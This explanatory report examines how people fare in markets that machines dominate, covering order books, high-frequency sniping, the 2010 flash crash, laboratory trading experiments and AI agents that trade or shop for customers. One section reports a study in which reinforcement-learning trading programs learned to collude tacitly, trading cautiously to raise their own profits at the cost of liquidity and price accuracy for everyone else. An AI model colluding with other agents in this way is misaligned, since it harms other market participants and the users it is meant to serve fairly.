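# What happens to human participants when AI agents dominate a shared environment

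## How machines came to dominate markets, and what "dominate" means

For most of the history of markets, people traded with each other. On a modern stock exchange, computer programs post a large part of the standing offers, and someone who buys a share on a phone will often buy it from a program without knowing. People still rely on these exchanges for pensions and savings. Exchanges are the best-documented example of an agent-dominated environment, which is a setting that people share with machines and in which the machines carry out most of the activity or set the terms on which others take part.

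The example matters outside finance because companies now offer AI agents that invest and shop for their customers. An AI agent is software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. If agents come to do most of the buying in shops, or most of the bidding for flats, people who still act for themselves in those markets will be in roughly the same position as a person trading shares today. What happened to human traders is evidence about that future, but it is imperfect because the programs on stock exchanges differ from the new agents in ways that could change the outcome.

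### How an electronic market works

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of all the standing offers to buy or sell one thing, sorted by price. Here is a small invented example for one company's shares.

| Offers to buy | Price | Offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.05 | 800 shares |
| | $10.01 | 300 shares |
| | $10.00 | 100 shares |
| 200 shares | $9.98 | |
| 500 shares | $9.97 | |
| 1,000 shares | $9.95 | |

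Every line in the book is a limit order, an instruction to buy at no more than a stated price or to sell at no less. It waits until somebody accepts it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which one can buy ($10.00) and the highest price at which one can sell ($9.98), here two cents.

Suppose a person sends a market order to buy 500 shares. The exchange matches it with the 100 shares at $10.00, then the 300 at $10.01, then 100 of the 800 at $10.05. The buyer pays $5,008, or a little under $10.02 a share, although the best price on the screen was $10.00. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.05, so the spread has widened from two cents to seven. An order for only 100 shares would have filled at exactly $10.00 and barely moved the price. Liquidity is how easily one can trade a given amount quickly without moving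 the price much. The book above is liquid for 100 shares and noticeably less so for 500.

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell, and who earn the spread. A market maker who bids $9.98 and asks $10.00 makes two cents a share when one trader sells to them and another then buys. But if the company announces a good profit and the share is suddenly worth $10.20, the offer to sell at $10.00 becomes a stale quote, an offer still standing after news has made its price wrong, and whoever reaches it first takes 20 cents a share from the market maker. The spread has to cover such losses. A market maker who can cancel faster loses less often and can afford a narrower spread, which is a large part of why machines took over the job.

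### From the trading floor to the algorithm

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes three waves of automation. In the first, electronic order books replaced the floor where brokers had met in person, and trading algorithms, programs that decide or execute trades, usually by rules their designers wrote, replaced the clerks. The second wave brought high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms react within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. By the late 2000s they had taken over market making on most trading venues. Early studies of liquidity mostly favoured the change, because spreads narrowed and quotes became more informative. But the flash crash of May 2010, a very fast, deep fall that mostly reversed within minutes, showed that it also had drawbacks. The third wave, still under way, consists of agents built on large language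 models.

The shift happened at different times in different countries. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that most share trading in India a decade ago still involved calling a dealer at a brokerage. Dealers handled more than 60% of turnover in the cash market for shares in the 2015 financial year, but about 25.1% in 2026.

Machines are usually said to do most of today's trading. Goehmann's *AI and the stock market* (2025) gives a typical estimate, 60 to 70% of trades, but names neither the market nor the origin of the figure. A bigger problem is that "algorithmic" trading can include trades that people decided to make. Under European Union rules, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of an order, beyond merely routing it. If a fund manager decides to buy a million shares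 and leaves the timing to a program, the purchase counts as algorithmic. A market could therefore be 70% algorithmic even if people chose nearly everything that was bought.

High-frequency trading is a narrower category, but it is still hard to measure. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, examined 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013 using two methods. In the first, it counted trading by firms that describe themselves as pure high-frequency traders. In the second, as WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains, it looked at how long orders lasted and how many were placed for each trade, which also brought in the fast trading desks of investment banks. According to CMS's *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), high-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method. Its share of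 orders was as high as three quarters, because fast firms post and cancel many orders for every trade they complete.

Those numbers are too old to quote as today's share, but India has a current figure. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a summary of a monthly report from India's National Stock Exchange, puts co-location at a record 43.4% of cash-market turnover. Co-location means that trading firms keep their computers inside the exchange's own data centre. The figure is based on where orders came from, so it includes slow programs housed there and leaves out fast ones housed elsewhere. It does at least measure money changing hands, and it is well above the dealers' one-quarter share.

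### Four senses of "dominate"

Machines can dominate a market through their share of the activity, their speed, their control over prices or other terms, or rules that suit them. These forms of dominance often occur separately, but in the stock market they tend to occur together, which makes them easy to treat as one thing.

Whether high-frequency trading dominates a market can depend on whether its share is measured by orders or by value traded. WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* describes an ESMA study in which high-frequency trading made up around 60% of orders but only 22% of the value traded.

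Speed helps a trader only when it matters whose order arrives first. In an auction, arriving a microsecond earlier hardly matters, because the exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them together at one price. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) reports that closing auctions, held at the end of the day, accounted for 24.5% of European on-exchange trading in February 2026, and periodic auctions, short ones that run during the day, for another 11.3%. More than a third of that trading therefore took place under rules that give speed little value, regardless of how many orders came from programs.

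People who trade in those auctions still mostly get prices set by the fast machines. Aldridge cites a 2019 ESMA review of periodic auctions, which found that traders had pegged 99.9% of their orders to reference prices from elsewhere, and that about 80% of the orders traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Whoever posts the best quotes in the continuous order book therefore also sets the price in the auctions. This control over prices probably matters more to a human buyer than how many orders the machines place, because a small number of machines can set the terms for everybody.

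Trading rules also affect how much traders gain from speed. Until 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange collected orders for a few seconds at a time and executed each batch together. It then switched to continuous trading, in which orders execute as soon as there is a match. Lee and colleagues, whose study Aldridge summarises, found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became more liquid and more accurately priced after the switch. But a larger part of the gains went to fast traders, and individuals who traded small companies' shares had bigger losses than before.

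Online shopping is the reverse case, because shops are being urged to adapt to machines that still place very few orders. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a page of data and advice from a company that checks merchants' orders for fraud, urges shops to make product data, prices and stock readable by agents, and to stop blocking all automated browsers. Yet *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150. If shops take the advice, the rules will favour machines well before machines account for a significant share of orders.

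### Whose gain, whose loss, and what kind

What happens to people depends on their relation to the market. Direct participants act in it themselves. Retail traders, who are individuals trading their own money, are direct participants if they choose and send their own orders. Represented participants have a program act on their behalf. Bystanders take no part in the market but are affected by it, like an employee whose firm can borrow less after its share price falls.

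A day trader tries to profit from small price movements, while a pension saver's fund buys shares through an algorithm and keeps them for decades. If high-frequency traders narrow the spread by a cent and also beat every human to each piece of news, the saver gains a little on each purchase and doesn't care who gets the news first. The day trader would save the same cent but could no longer make a living from trading. Averaging the two outcomes would hide the saver's small gain and the day trader's large loss.

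A single app setting can determine whether a person acts in a market or is represented in it. The American broker Robinhood (2026) lets customers hand trading to an AI agent. By default, the customer still decides on every trade, if only by approving or rejecting it. Customers can turn approval off at any time, which makes them represented participants who have set a strategy and some limits.

This report also distinguishes three kinds of harm. Worse treatment means that machines leave people with poorer terms than they would get among people, or than other machines get. Misprediction is a systematic error in an agent's model of how people will behave. Marginalisation means that people lose presence, function or influence in an environment they used to share or run. A single event can involve all three, but each can also occur alone.

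For worse treatment alone, take a simulation that the economist Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes. Learning programs bought after good news, pushed the price above what the news justified, and sold out at a profit as the price came back down. The losers were traders who buy because a price is rising. Nothing in the scheme depends on a mistake about those traders. It works because they behave exactly as expected, and it needs them to stay in the market. (They were simulated as well, so the experiment illustrates the harm and cannot show how often real people suffer it.)

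In a hypothetical case, a bargaining agent expects a human seller to accept any price above cost, because other agents do. It makes the person the same low offer it makes everyone, but the person takes offence and walks away, and both sides lose a deal they wanted. Misprediction alone caused the loss, since the agent did not single the person out for worse terms and the person still has a place in the market.

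The Indian dealers were marginalised even if every customer now gets a better price, because their share of turnover fell by more than half in about a decade. Some of the business they lost may have gone to people rather than programs, since customers now also trade for themselves on phones, which carried a record 31% of trading in index options in May 2026. The New York Stock Exchange's temporary closure of its floor in 2020 gives clearer evidence of what human intermediaries contributed.

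### How AI agents differ from trading algorithms

The boundary between AI agents and earlier trading algorithms is blurry. In Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026), Liz Martin, who runs the institutional business of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes trading by agents as the next step after the machine-learning methods trading firms have long used. In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance on supervising algorithmic trading that also covers AI. Still, four differences between agents and earlier algorithms seem large enough to affect what happens to people.

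Goldstein stresses that the new programs find their own strategies, whereas a traditional trading algorithm follows instructions. The programs in his experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with profit as the score. Each program keeps a table estimating how much each action will earn in each situation. After each action, it moves the matching estimate part of the way towards the profit it observed. If new results have a weight of one tenth, an estimate of 10 followed by a profit of 4 becomes 9.4. (The full formula also counts expected later profits.) At first the program often tries actions at random, but as its estimates improve, it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

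The researchers gave several such programs information about an asset's value and let them trade on it. The programs colluded, although they exchanged no messages and had no instruction to cooperate. Had they competed, each would have traded aggressively on the information and reduced the others' profits. Instead they traded cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, both when random noise in the market was low and when it was high, though not in between. At low noise, the programs had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. At high noise, a few bad experiences had led them to abandon aggressive strategies altogether, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both conditions, liquidity was lower and prices carried less information than under competition, which is bad for anyone who has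 to trade in that market.

Goldstein thinks these results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, can't tell a laboratory from the field. That seems right about a table of numbers, but the results still may not carry over, because the other traders in the simulation follow simple fixed patterns, whereas real ones notice that they are losing money and change what they do. Goldstein also points out that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can check this in a real market.

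Language is another difference. An order book records only prices and quantities, while an agent built on a language model can take instructions in ordinary words, read a product page and answer a seller. Robinhood's customers set up an agent by naming it, choosing a model and chatting with it about strategy. Once the parties can talk, they can also persuade, flatter, bargain and mislead.

AI agents also work outside finance, in places with much weaker record-keeping. An exchange has a rulebook and a supervisor, and its computers log each order. An agent on a shop's website may fill in the same forms as a human customer. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders in the week of 23 November 2026 went through stores' ordinary pages, up from 15% in early September. The other 20% went through protocols that let a store hand its checkout to an agent.

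Many agents may share one underlying model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the broker's users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Robinhood is making one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which will presumably attract many users to it. Goehmann blames the 2010 crash partly on algorithms with similar settings that triggered one another. Trading firms had a reason to keep their programs different and secret, but the many customers who use the same model do not, and they may not know that they are all on the same side of a trade. How similarly their agents would act, given different instructions and savings, is an open question.

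### Where agents trade and buy in late 2026

Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' own AI agents in May 2026, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. That is about one in 200 of the broker's users, whom Ang puts at roughly 29 million. Agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, but the tools provide market data as well as trading, so not every use is a trade. On 29 September the company announced agents inside its own app, for customers who would never connect one themselves. The cryptocurrency exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features.

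Few of the headline figures on AI in shopping measure purchases made by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI traffic rose 91% in a year. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. Forter counts only orders placed by an agent. These were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and their average value was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Three agents placed 90% of them: Meta's Muse (53%), Grok (19%) and ChatGPT (18%).

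Growth of 197 times is compatible with a share of one order in 6,150 because the starting point was close to zero. If the two counts describe similar shops, another year of the same growth would bring agents to about 3% of orders. That would still be far from domination by share, but three companies would by then have considerable influence over what those buyers see.

Some people in the business expect trading to change faster. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, told Ang that trading with agents instead of clicking buttons will be the norm by 2028, with the turning point in 2027. His company serves that market, which is a reason for some skepticism about the date. Goldstein, who isn't selling an app, expects people to remain because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, while AI agents are better at processing market data and learning from prices.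 If Goldstein is right, most markets will be hybrids in which people and programs trade with each other.

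## What speed does to slower participants

Share prices often move in response to other prices. When futures on the S&P 500 (contracts on the later value of an index of large American companies) jump in Chicago, funds that track the index and related shares around the world become more valuable at the same moment. For an instant, many of the standing offers to sell them are stale quotes, meaning they are still at the old prices. Buying at those prices before the sellers can withdraw their offers is what traders call sniping and economists call latency arbitrage. Only very fast firms can do it, and part of the cost falls on people who have never heard of it.

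### How sniping widens the spread

Suppose a share in an index fund is worth $9.99, and a market maker bids $9.98 for it and offers it at $10.00. A price jump in Chicago then makes the share worth $10.09. Several high-frequency traders see the jump at almost the same time. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the $10.00 offer, while the others send orders to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains or loses. If a buying order arrives first, its sender buys a share worth $10.09 for $10.00, the market maker loses nine cents, and the remaining messages fail.

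No firm in this race knows anything the others don't, whereas in older explanations of the spread, market makers lose money to traders with private information. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) explains that sniping would continue even if every firm had the same information and equipment, because the exchange would still process one message before the rest. Exchanges inherited this rule from human trading, where nobody measured the order of arrival to a millionth of a second.

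Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model how wide the spread must be to cover these losses, and a simplified version needs only one equation. Let h be the half-spread, which is the distance between what the share is worth and the price at which the market maker sells or buys it. Ordinary investors arrive at rate a, and each pays h. The value of the share jumps by J at rate b, and each jump costs the market maker J − h, because the sniper pays the half-spread too. The market maker breaks even when

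a·h = b·(J − h), which gives h = bJ / (a + b).

With nine investors for every jump, and jumps of 10 cents, h is 1 cent. The nine investors pay 9 cents between them, which is exactly what the sniper takes. Someone who buys 500 shares pays $5 towards races in which they took no part. If only four investors arrive per jump, h rises to 2 cents, and if only one does, it rises to 5. Sniping therefore costs most per share where ordinary investors are scarce. (The equation leaves out private information, wages and the risk of holding shares, all of which widen real spreads further.)

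This equation describes a slow market maker, who loses every race. A fast one sometimes cancels in time, so one might expect competition between fast firms to push the spread below 1 cent. In the model it doesn't, because a fast firm can always snipe instead. Here is what each kind of firm earns per jump if there are three equally fast firms and h is 1 cent:

| | From investors | From races, on average | Total |
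|---|---|---|---|
| Slow market maker | +9 cents | −9 cents | 0 |
| Fast market maker | +9 cents | −6 cents | +3 cents |
| Fast sniper | 0 | +3 cents | +3 cents |

The fast market maker races against two equally fast snipers and so loses two out of three races. If it narrowed the spread, it would earn less than 3 cents and would do better to switch to sniping. Speed lets a market maker afford a narrower spread, but once several firms are equally fast, they keep the saving. A slow market maker can stay in business at the same price only by earning nothing, which is hard for anyone who lives on the income. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports a similar result from a laboratory market, where fast algorithms that posted offers increased the total gains from trade but the human traders got none of the increase.

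The fast firms don't keep all of their 3 cents either, because speed is expensive. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If every firm stayed slow, they would all save the cost of the equipment, but a firm that stays slow alone loses money to faster ones, so they all invest. They have paid for microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables and sites on the roofs of exchanges. Budish and colleagues blame the race on the design of the exchanges, and would rather have them execute orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second.

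### What the races cost, and who pays

For years nobody could say how common these races were, because ordinary market data leave out the traders who lost. They show that somebody bought at $10.00, but not that four others tried to and failed. To find the failed attempts, Aquilina and colleagues needed the messages that traders and the exchange send each other. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The set of about 2.2 billion messages covers shares in the 350 largest listed British companies over nine weeks from August to October 2015.

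The researchers counted a race whenever at least two users tried to trade on, or cancel, offers in the same share at the same price and almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. At least one user had to be trying to trade, because two cancellations don't compete with each other. Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's and got ahead only because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

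About 22% of the trading volume in those 100 shares took place in races. That figure rises to 44% if "almost the same time" means within 3 thousandths of a second, the widest window the researchers tried. The average race was worth only about £2, and in one race in five the winner had lost money a second later. But there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Their range for the global figure is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, and they put it at $7 billion for 2020, an unusually busy year. I trust the British figure much more than the global one, which assumes that other exchanges resemble London's.

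The races cost an individual very little, about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this when they save for retirement. A large fund has more reason to care, since eliminating the races would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%. Even with the races, trading had become much cheaper overall than it was when people ran the markets.

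Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that the snipers took, so on balance money flowed to them from everyone else. The other participants were mostly professional firms too, and the messages can't show how many of the losing offers came from people trading manually. But a retail trader who leaves an order to sell at $10.00 unattended is exposed in the same way as the slow market maker, and will lose any race over that order. Unlike the market maker, the retail trader has no stream of other customers from whom to recover the loss.

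### Whether speed separates people from machines

A race that ends within 10 millionths of a second is over long before any person could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) went much further in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, concluding that on very short timescales there is a separate market with only machines in it. They searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011, millisecond by millisecond, for tiny crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times before ticking up, and fall by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern in the upward direction. They found 18,520 of these events, which is more than ten per trading day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) still puts them at about a dozen a day in the American stock market.

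Johnson and colleagues argued that the events were too short and reversed too quickly for news to be a likely cause. A price that falls 1% and recovers within a second would need bad news and then equally important good news within that second. They concluded that the programs caused the events by reacting to each other, and that the market changes abruptly at about one second, roughly the time a person needs to notice something and respond. Machines and people trade with each other over longer periods, but only machines trade over shorter ones.

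Many of the events have a simpler explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. A big enough order, like the earlier one for 500 shares, moves the price by itself, and an exchange can execute all of it within a few milliseconds, whether a program or a person sent it. Prices also recovered less reliably than the name "mini flash crash" suggests, since fewer than 40% had recovered completely after 100 further trades.

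So the brevity of an event doesn't prove that only machines took part in it. A person may have sent the order that started it, and another person's limit order may have been waiting in the book when the price reached it. But people can't respond within a second, whether by cancelling an order or by deciding that the new price is a bargain. That is enough to put them at a disadvantage, even if machines don't trade in a separate market.

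### A laboratory test

The stronger claim, that speed makes people and machines trade less with each other, is hard to check on a real exchange, where outsiders can't see which traders are people and which are machines. Cartlidge and Cliff tested it in a laboratory in March 2012, for the British government, and reported the results in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*. They recruited 24 students at the University of Bristol and put them in groups of six, three buyers and three sellers. Each group traded for six ten-minute rounds against three buying and three selling programs. The students received £25 each, and the two who made the most profit also won an iPad.

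During a round, each trader received a series of permits. A buyer's permit might allow a purchase at any price up to 280, so a buyer who paid 260 made a profit of 20. Whenever a person received a permit, a program in the same role received an identical one, so people and programs had the same opportunities. Trading was anonymous, so nobody could choose whether to trade with a person or a program. If speed made no difference, about half of the trades should have been between a person and a program, and the other half between two people or two programs.

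All the programs used the same strategy, which learns from recent trades how aggressively to bid. The researchers varied only how long a program paused between actions, from a tenth of a second, much faster than any person could act, to ten seconds.

| Pause between actions | Rounds | Trades within a group | Trades across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
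| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Only the fastest programs pushed the share of trades within groups reliably above half. Even then, people and programs traded with each other about five-sixths as often as they would have in a fully mixed market, so the separation was partial at most. It also grew gradually as the programs got faster, whereas Johnson and colleagues had described an abrupt change. A fuller report by Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, suggests that this pattern arose partly because slow programs left their offers unchanged for longer, which gave people time to accept them.

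The experiment was small, with five or six usable rounds at each speed, and the rounds weren't fully independent because each student played in six of them. The slow programs were faster than the table implies, since a new permit or a completed trade woke them early. Each student could only buy or only sell, which ruled out market making and therefore the kind of sudden crash that Johnson and colleagues had counted. Only half of the traders were programs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to people in a market that machines dominate. Cartlidge and Cliff leave that question for later work and call their evidence tentative until somebody replicates it independently.

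They had good reason for caution. Two weeks earlier, they had run 24 rounds on the same platform, and a software bug had produced results that made no sense to them. Whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer was less than 15%, a program would accept the other side's price, even a poor one. The students caught on, posted prices that favoured themselves and waited for the programs to accept. In 63.1% of all trades, a program accepted a human's offer. After the researchers cut the threshold to 1%, the pattern in the table appeared. The bug had also affected their 2011 experiments, in which fast programs seemed to make the whole market less efficient. They now advise readers to regard those conclusions with "extreme doubt".

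The bug was a single badly chosen setting, yet it made trades between people and programs the most common kind. How much the two groups trade with each other, and who profits, therefore depend on the terms the programs are set to accept as well as on their speed.

People may also help steady a market when it is slow enough for them to take part. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) mentions a 2016 pilot study at a university in Ningbo, China, with programs that could place loss-making orders. Prices settled at the level expected in theory when the programs paused for ten seconds between actions, but not when they paused for a tenth of a second. Cartlidge and Cliff think that people had dampened the programs' odd behaviour at the slower speed but couldn't keep up with it at the faster one. This is plausible, but a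 pilot study is weak evidence for it.

### Speed where AI agents buy goods

Speed matters when goods are scarce, as with concert tickets or a flat at a good price, because sellers often serve buyers in order of arrival, as an exchange does. In most shops it doesn't matter who arrives first. If a shop has a thousand identical kettles at $40, an agent that orders in one second gets the same deal as a person who takes an hour.

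Speed also matters when a seller's price is out of date. Suppose someone sells collectible cards online and updates the prices by hand. A card listed at $50 suddenly becomes worth $80, and an agent that watches the market buys it before the seller notices. By the same break-even equation, if there are nine ordinary buyers for every such jump of $30, the seller has to add $3 to the price of each card to make up for the loss. The comparison isn't exact, because an online seller can often cancel an order before shipping, while a market maker usually has to honour a trade.

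Even when no rule favours speed, faster businesses can gain an advantage if buyers' agents don't wait for other offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others made offers for businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

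In the simulated market, the first offer won because of how the customers' agents chose, and customers were worse off whenever a better offer came later. This should be easier to fix than the advantage of speed on a stock exchange, where the rules favor the first order and no trader can opt out. A customer, or the company that supplies the agent, could have it collect offers for an hour and then compare them. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may already choose more carefully.

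If buyers' agents don't wait for slower replies, the businesses with the most to lose are those where a person answers enquiries. An agent can reply in seconds, but a florist who replies between customers may take an hour, and by then the buyer's agent will have ordered elsewhere. The florist could use an agent to send the first offer, but would then be represented by an agent in a market where they used to deal with customers directly.

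## Why liquidity is plentiful in calm markets and vanishes in a crash

Sniping makes each trade slightly more expensive, but automation as a whole has made trading cheaper for both individuals and funds. However, the firms that now supply most of the standing offers are largely free to withdraw them at any time. On 6 May 2010, many of them did so within minutes of each other, and people who had left orders to sell got prices that made no sense.

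### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

Spreads narrowed as trading algorithms became common, but that alone doesn't show that the algorithms were responsible. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) tested whether they were by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Every share there had a specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trading in it orderly, whose clerks typed in the best bid and offer by hand. In 2003 the exchange gave this job to software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, so that traders' programs could respond sooner. It began with six large companies on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May. Until then, the researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't, in the same market conditions.

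The researchers couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they used the number of electronic messages as a stand-in. Among the largest fifth of companies, messages rose by about half after the switch, far more than people could have managed by typing faster. The quoted half-spread in those shares, which averaged about five basis points over 2001 to 2005, narrowed by half a basis point. The half-spread that traders actually paid narrowed by only 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase.

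Investors might have saved more if the firms supplying the offers hadn't kept part of the gain. Part of the spread covers these firms' losses to faster or better-informed traders, and they keep the rest as revenue. For the largest companies' stocks, a one-step increase in the researchers' measure of automation ($100 less trading per message) cut those losses by 0.53 basis points, presumably because programs could cancel stale quotes in time. But the firms' revenue rose by 0.35 basis points, so investors saved only 0.18, about a third of the gain. Hendershott and his colleagues had expected competition to lower that revenue. They suspect it rose because only a few firms had good algorithms at first.

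The number of shares on offer at the best price also fell. This made no difference to someone buying 100 shares, and the researchers calculate that most large buyers were still better off. They found no clear effect on spreads for smaller companies, possibly because most of these companies switched on the last day, which left little to compare.

The result for large companies remained in the journal version, *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (2011). Jones, one of the three researchers, later reviewed the wider literature in *What do we know about high frequency trading* (2013) and reported that liquidity improved every time a change in market structure brought in more high-frequency trading. These findings are averages, though, and most trading days are calm. Share prices were generally rising during the New York experiment, and Hendershott and colleagues warned that in a sharp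 fall the firms might "simply turn off their machines".

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These are S&P 500 futures that trade only electronically, and selling them would protect the company if the shares it owned fell further. The media identified the seller as Waddell & Reed (Marron, 2010, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*).

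*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed, written by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule normally keeps a large seller from overwhelming the buyers. Traders generally take high volume as a sign of good liquidity, as Benefits Canada explains.

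But volume includes every resale. Suppose that 20,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. The firms that buy them don't want to keep them, so they resell them to each other, and volume climbs to 40,000. The algorithm now sells 3,600 a minute, even though no one new wants to own the contracts. High-frequency traders similarly passed contracts back and forth among themselves that afternoon because there were too few longer-term buyers to take them, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

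By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 standing offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Further trades could have set off a chain of automatic sales, so the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could place and cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

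### Why the buyers ran out

Kirilenko and his colleagues obtained records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked first for intermediaries, meaning accounts that buy and sell all day without keeping much. An account qualified if it met three conditions on the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least ten contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of what it had traded.
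- During the day, its position typically strayed from that final level by no more than 0.5% of what it had traded.

The researchers labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, market makers. They sorted the accounts by how they traded before the crash, so an account stayed in its group even if it traded differently on 6 May. The records don't show which market makers were people, so the comparison is between faster and slower traders, not strictly between machines and humans.

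The two groups' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. While prices were falling on 6 May, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of those extra contracts. Many of them were probably selling the matching shares as they bought futures, which would have carried the fall into the stock market.

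Trading volume was more than double the average of the previous three days, so it didn't reveal the shortage of liquidity. Although the high-frequency traders' share of that volume fell from 34% to 29%, they were trading far more contracts than usual without holding on to them.

High-frequency traders had never held many contracts, and the study's most surprising result is that they behaved during the crash much as they did on any other day. Second by second, they normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. They accounted for about 34% of all buying at the asking price, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose, as one would expect from sniping. The slower market makers normally bought as the price fell. The researchers found no significant overall change in the high-frequency traders' pattern while prices fell on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did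 change.

The high-frequency traders and the market makers both bought at first. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped further. The market makers held theirs until after the pause. In *‘Flash Crash’* (2017), a summary for general readers, Kirilenko and his colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders are "not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers". Selling within seconds of buying does little harm while new buyers keep arriving, but it pushes the price down when they stop. Liquidity can therefore vanish even if the fastest firms trade as they usually do.

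### The dispute over the cause

The exchange where E-minis trade defended the seller, calling its orders legitimate and noting that they made up only 1.3% of the day's volume (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). That share is misleading because resales had inflated the volume. The seller sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, almost six times as many as the intermediaries ever held and about equal to the entire gap between longer-term selling and buying.

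The timing of the remaining sales is a better defence of the seller. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the seller kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were recovering. So the algorithm must have sold more than half of its contracts, some 40,000, after the worst of the crash. An order of this size was evidently dangerous only when buyers were scarce.

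WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reports that most people at a trading conference that autumn doubted that one order could explain the day. Different attendees blamed the fund's algorithm, the firms that had stopped making markets, the brokers and the retail investors. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also found "no one culprit". Years later American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, but how much they contributed to the crash remains disputed.

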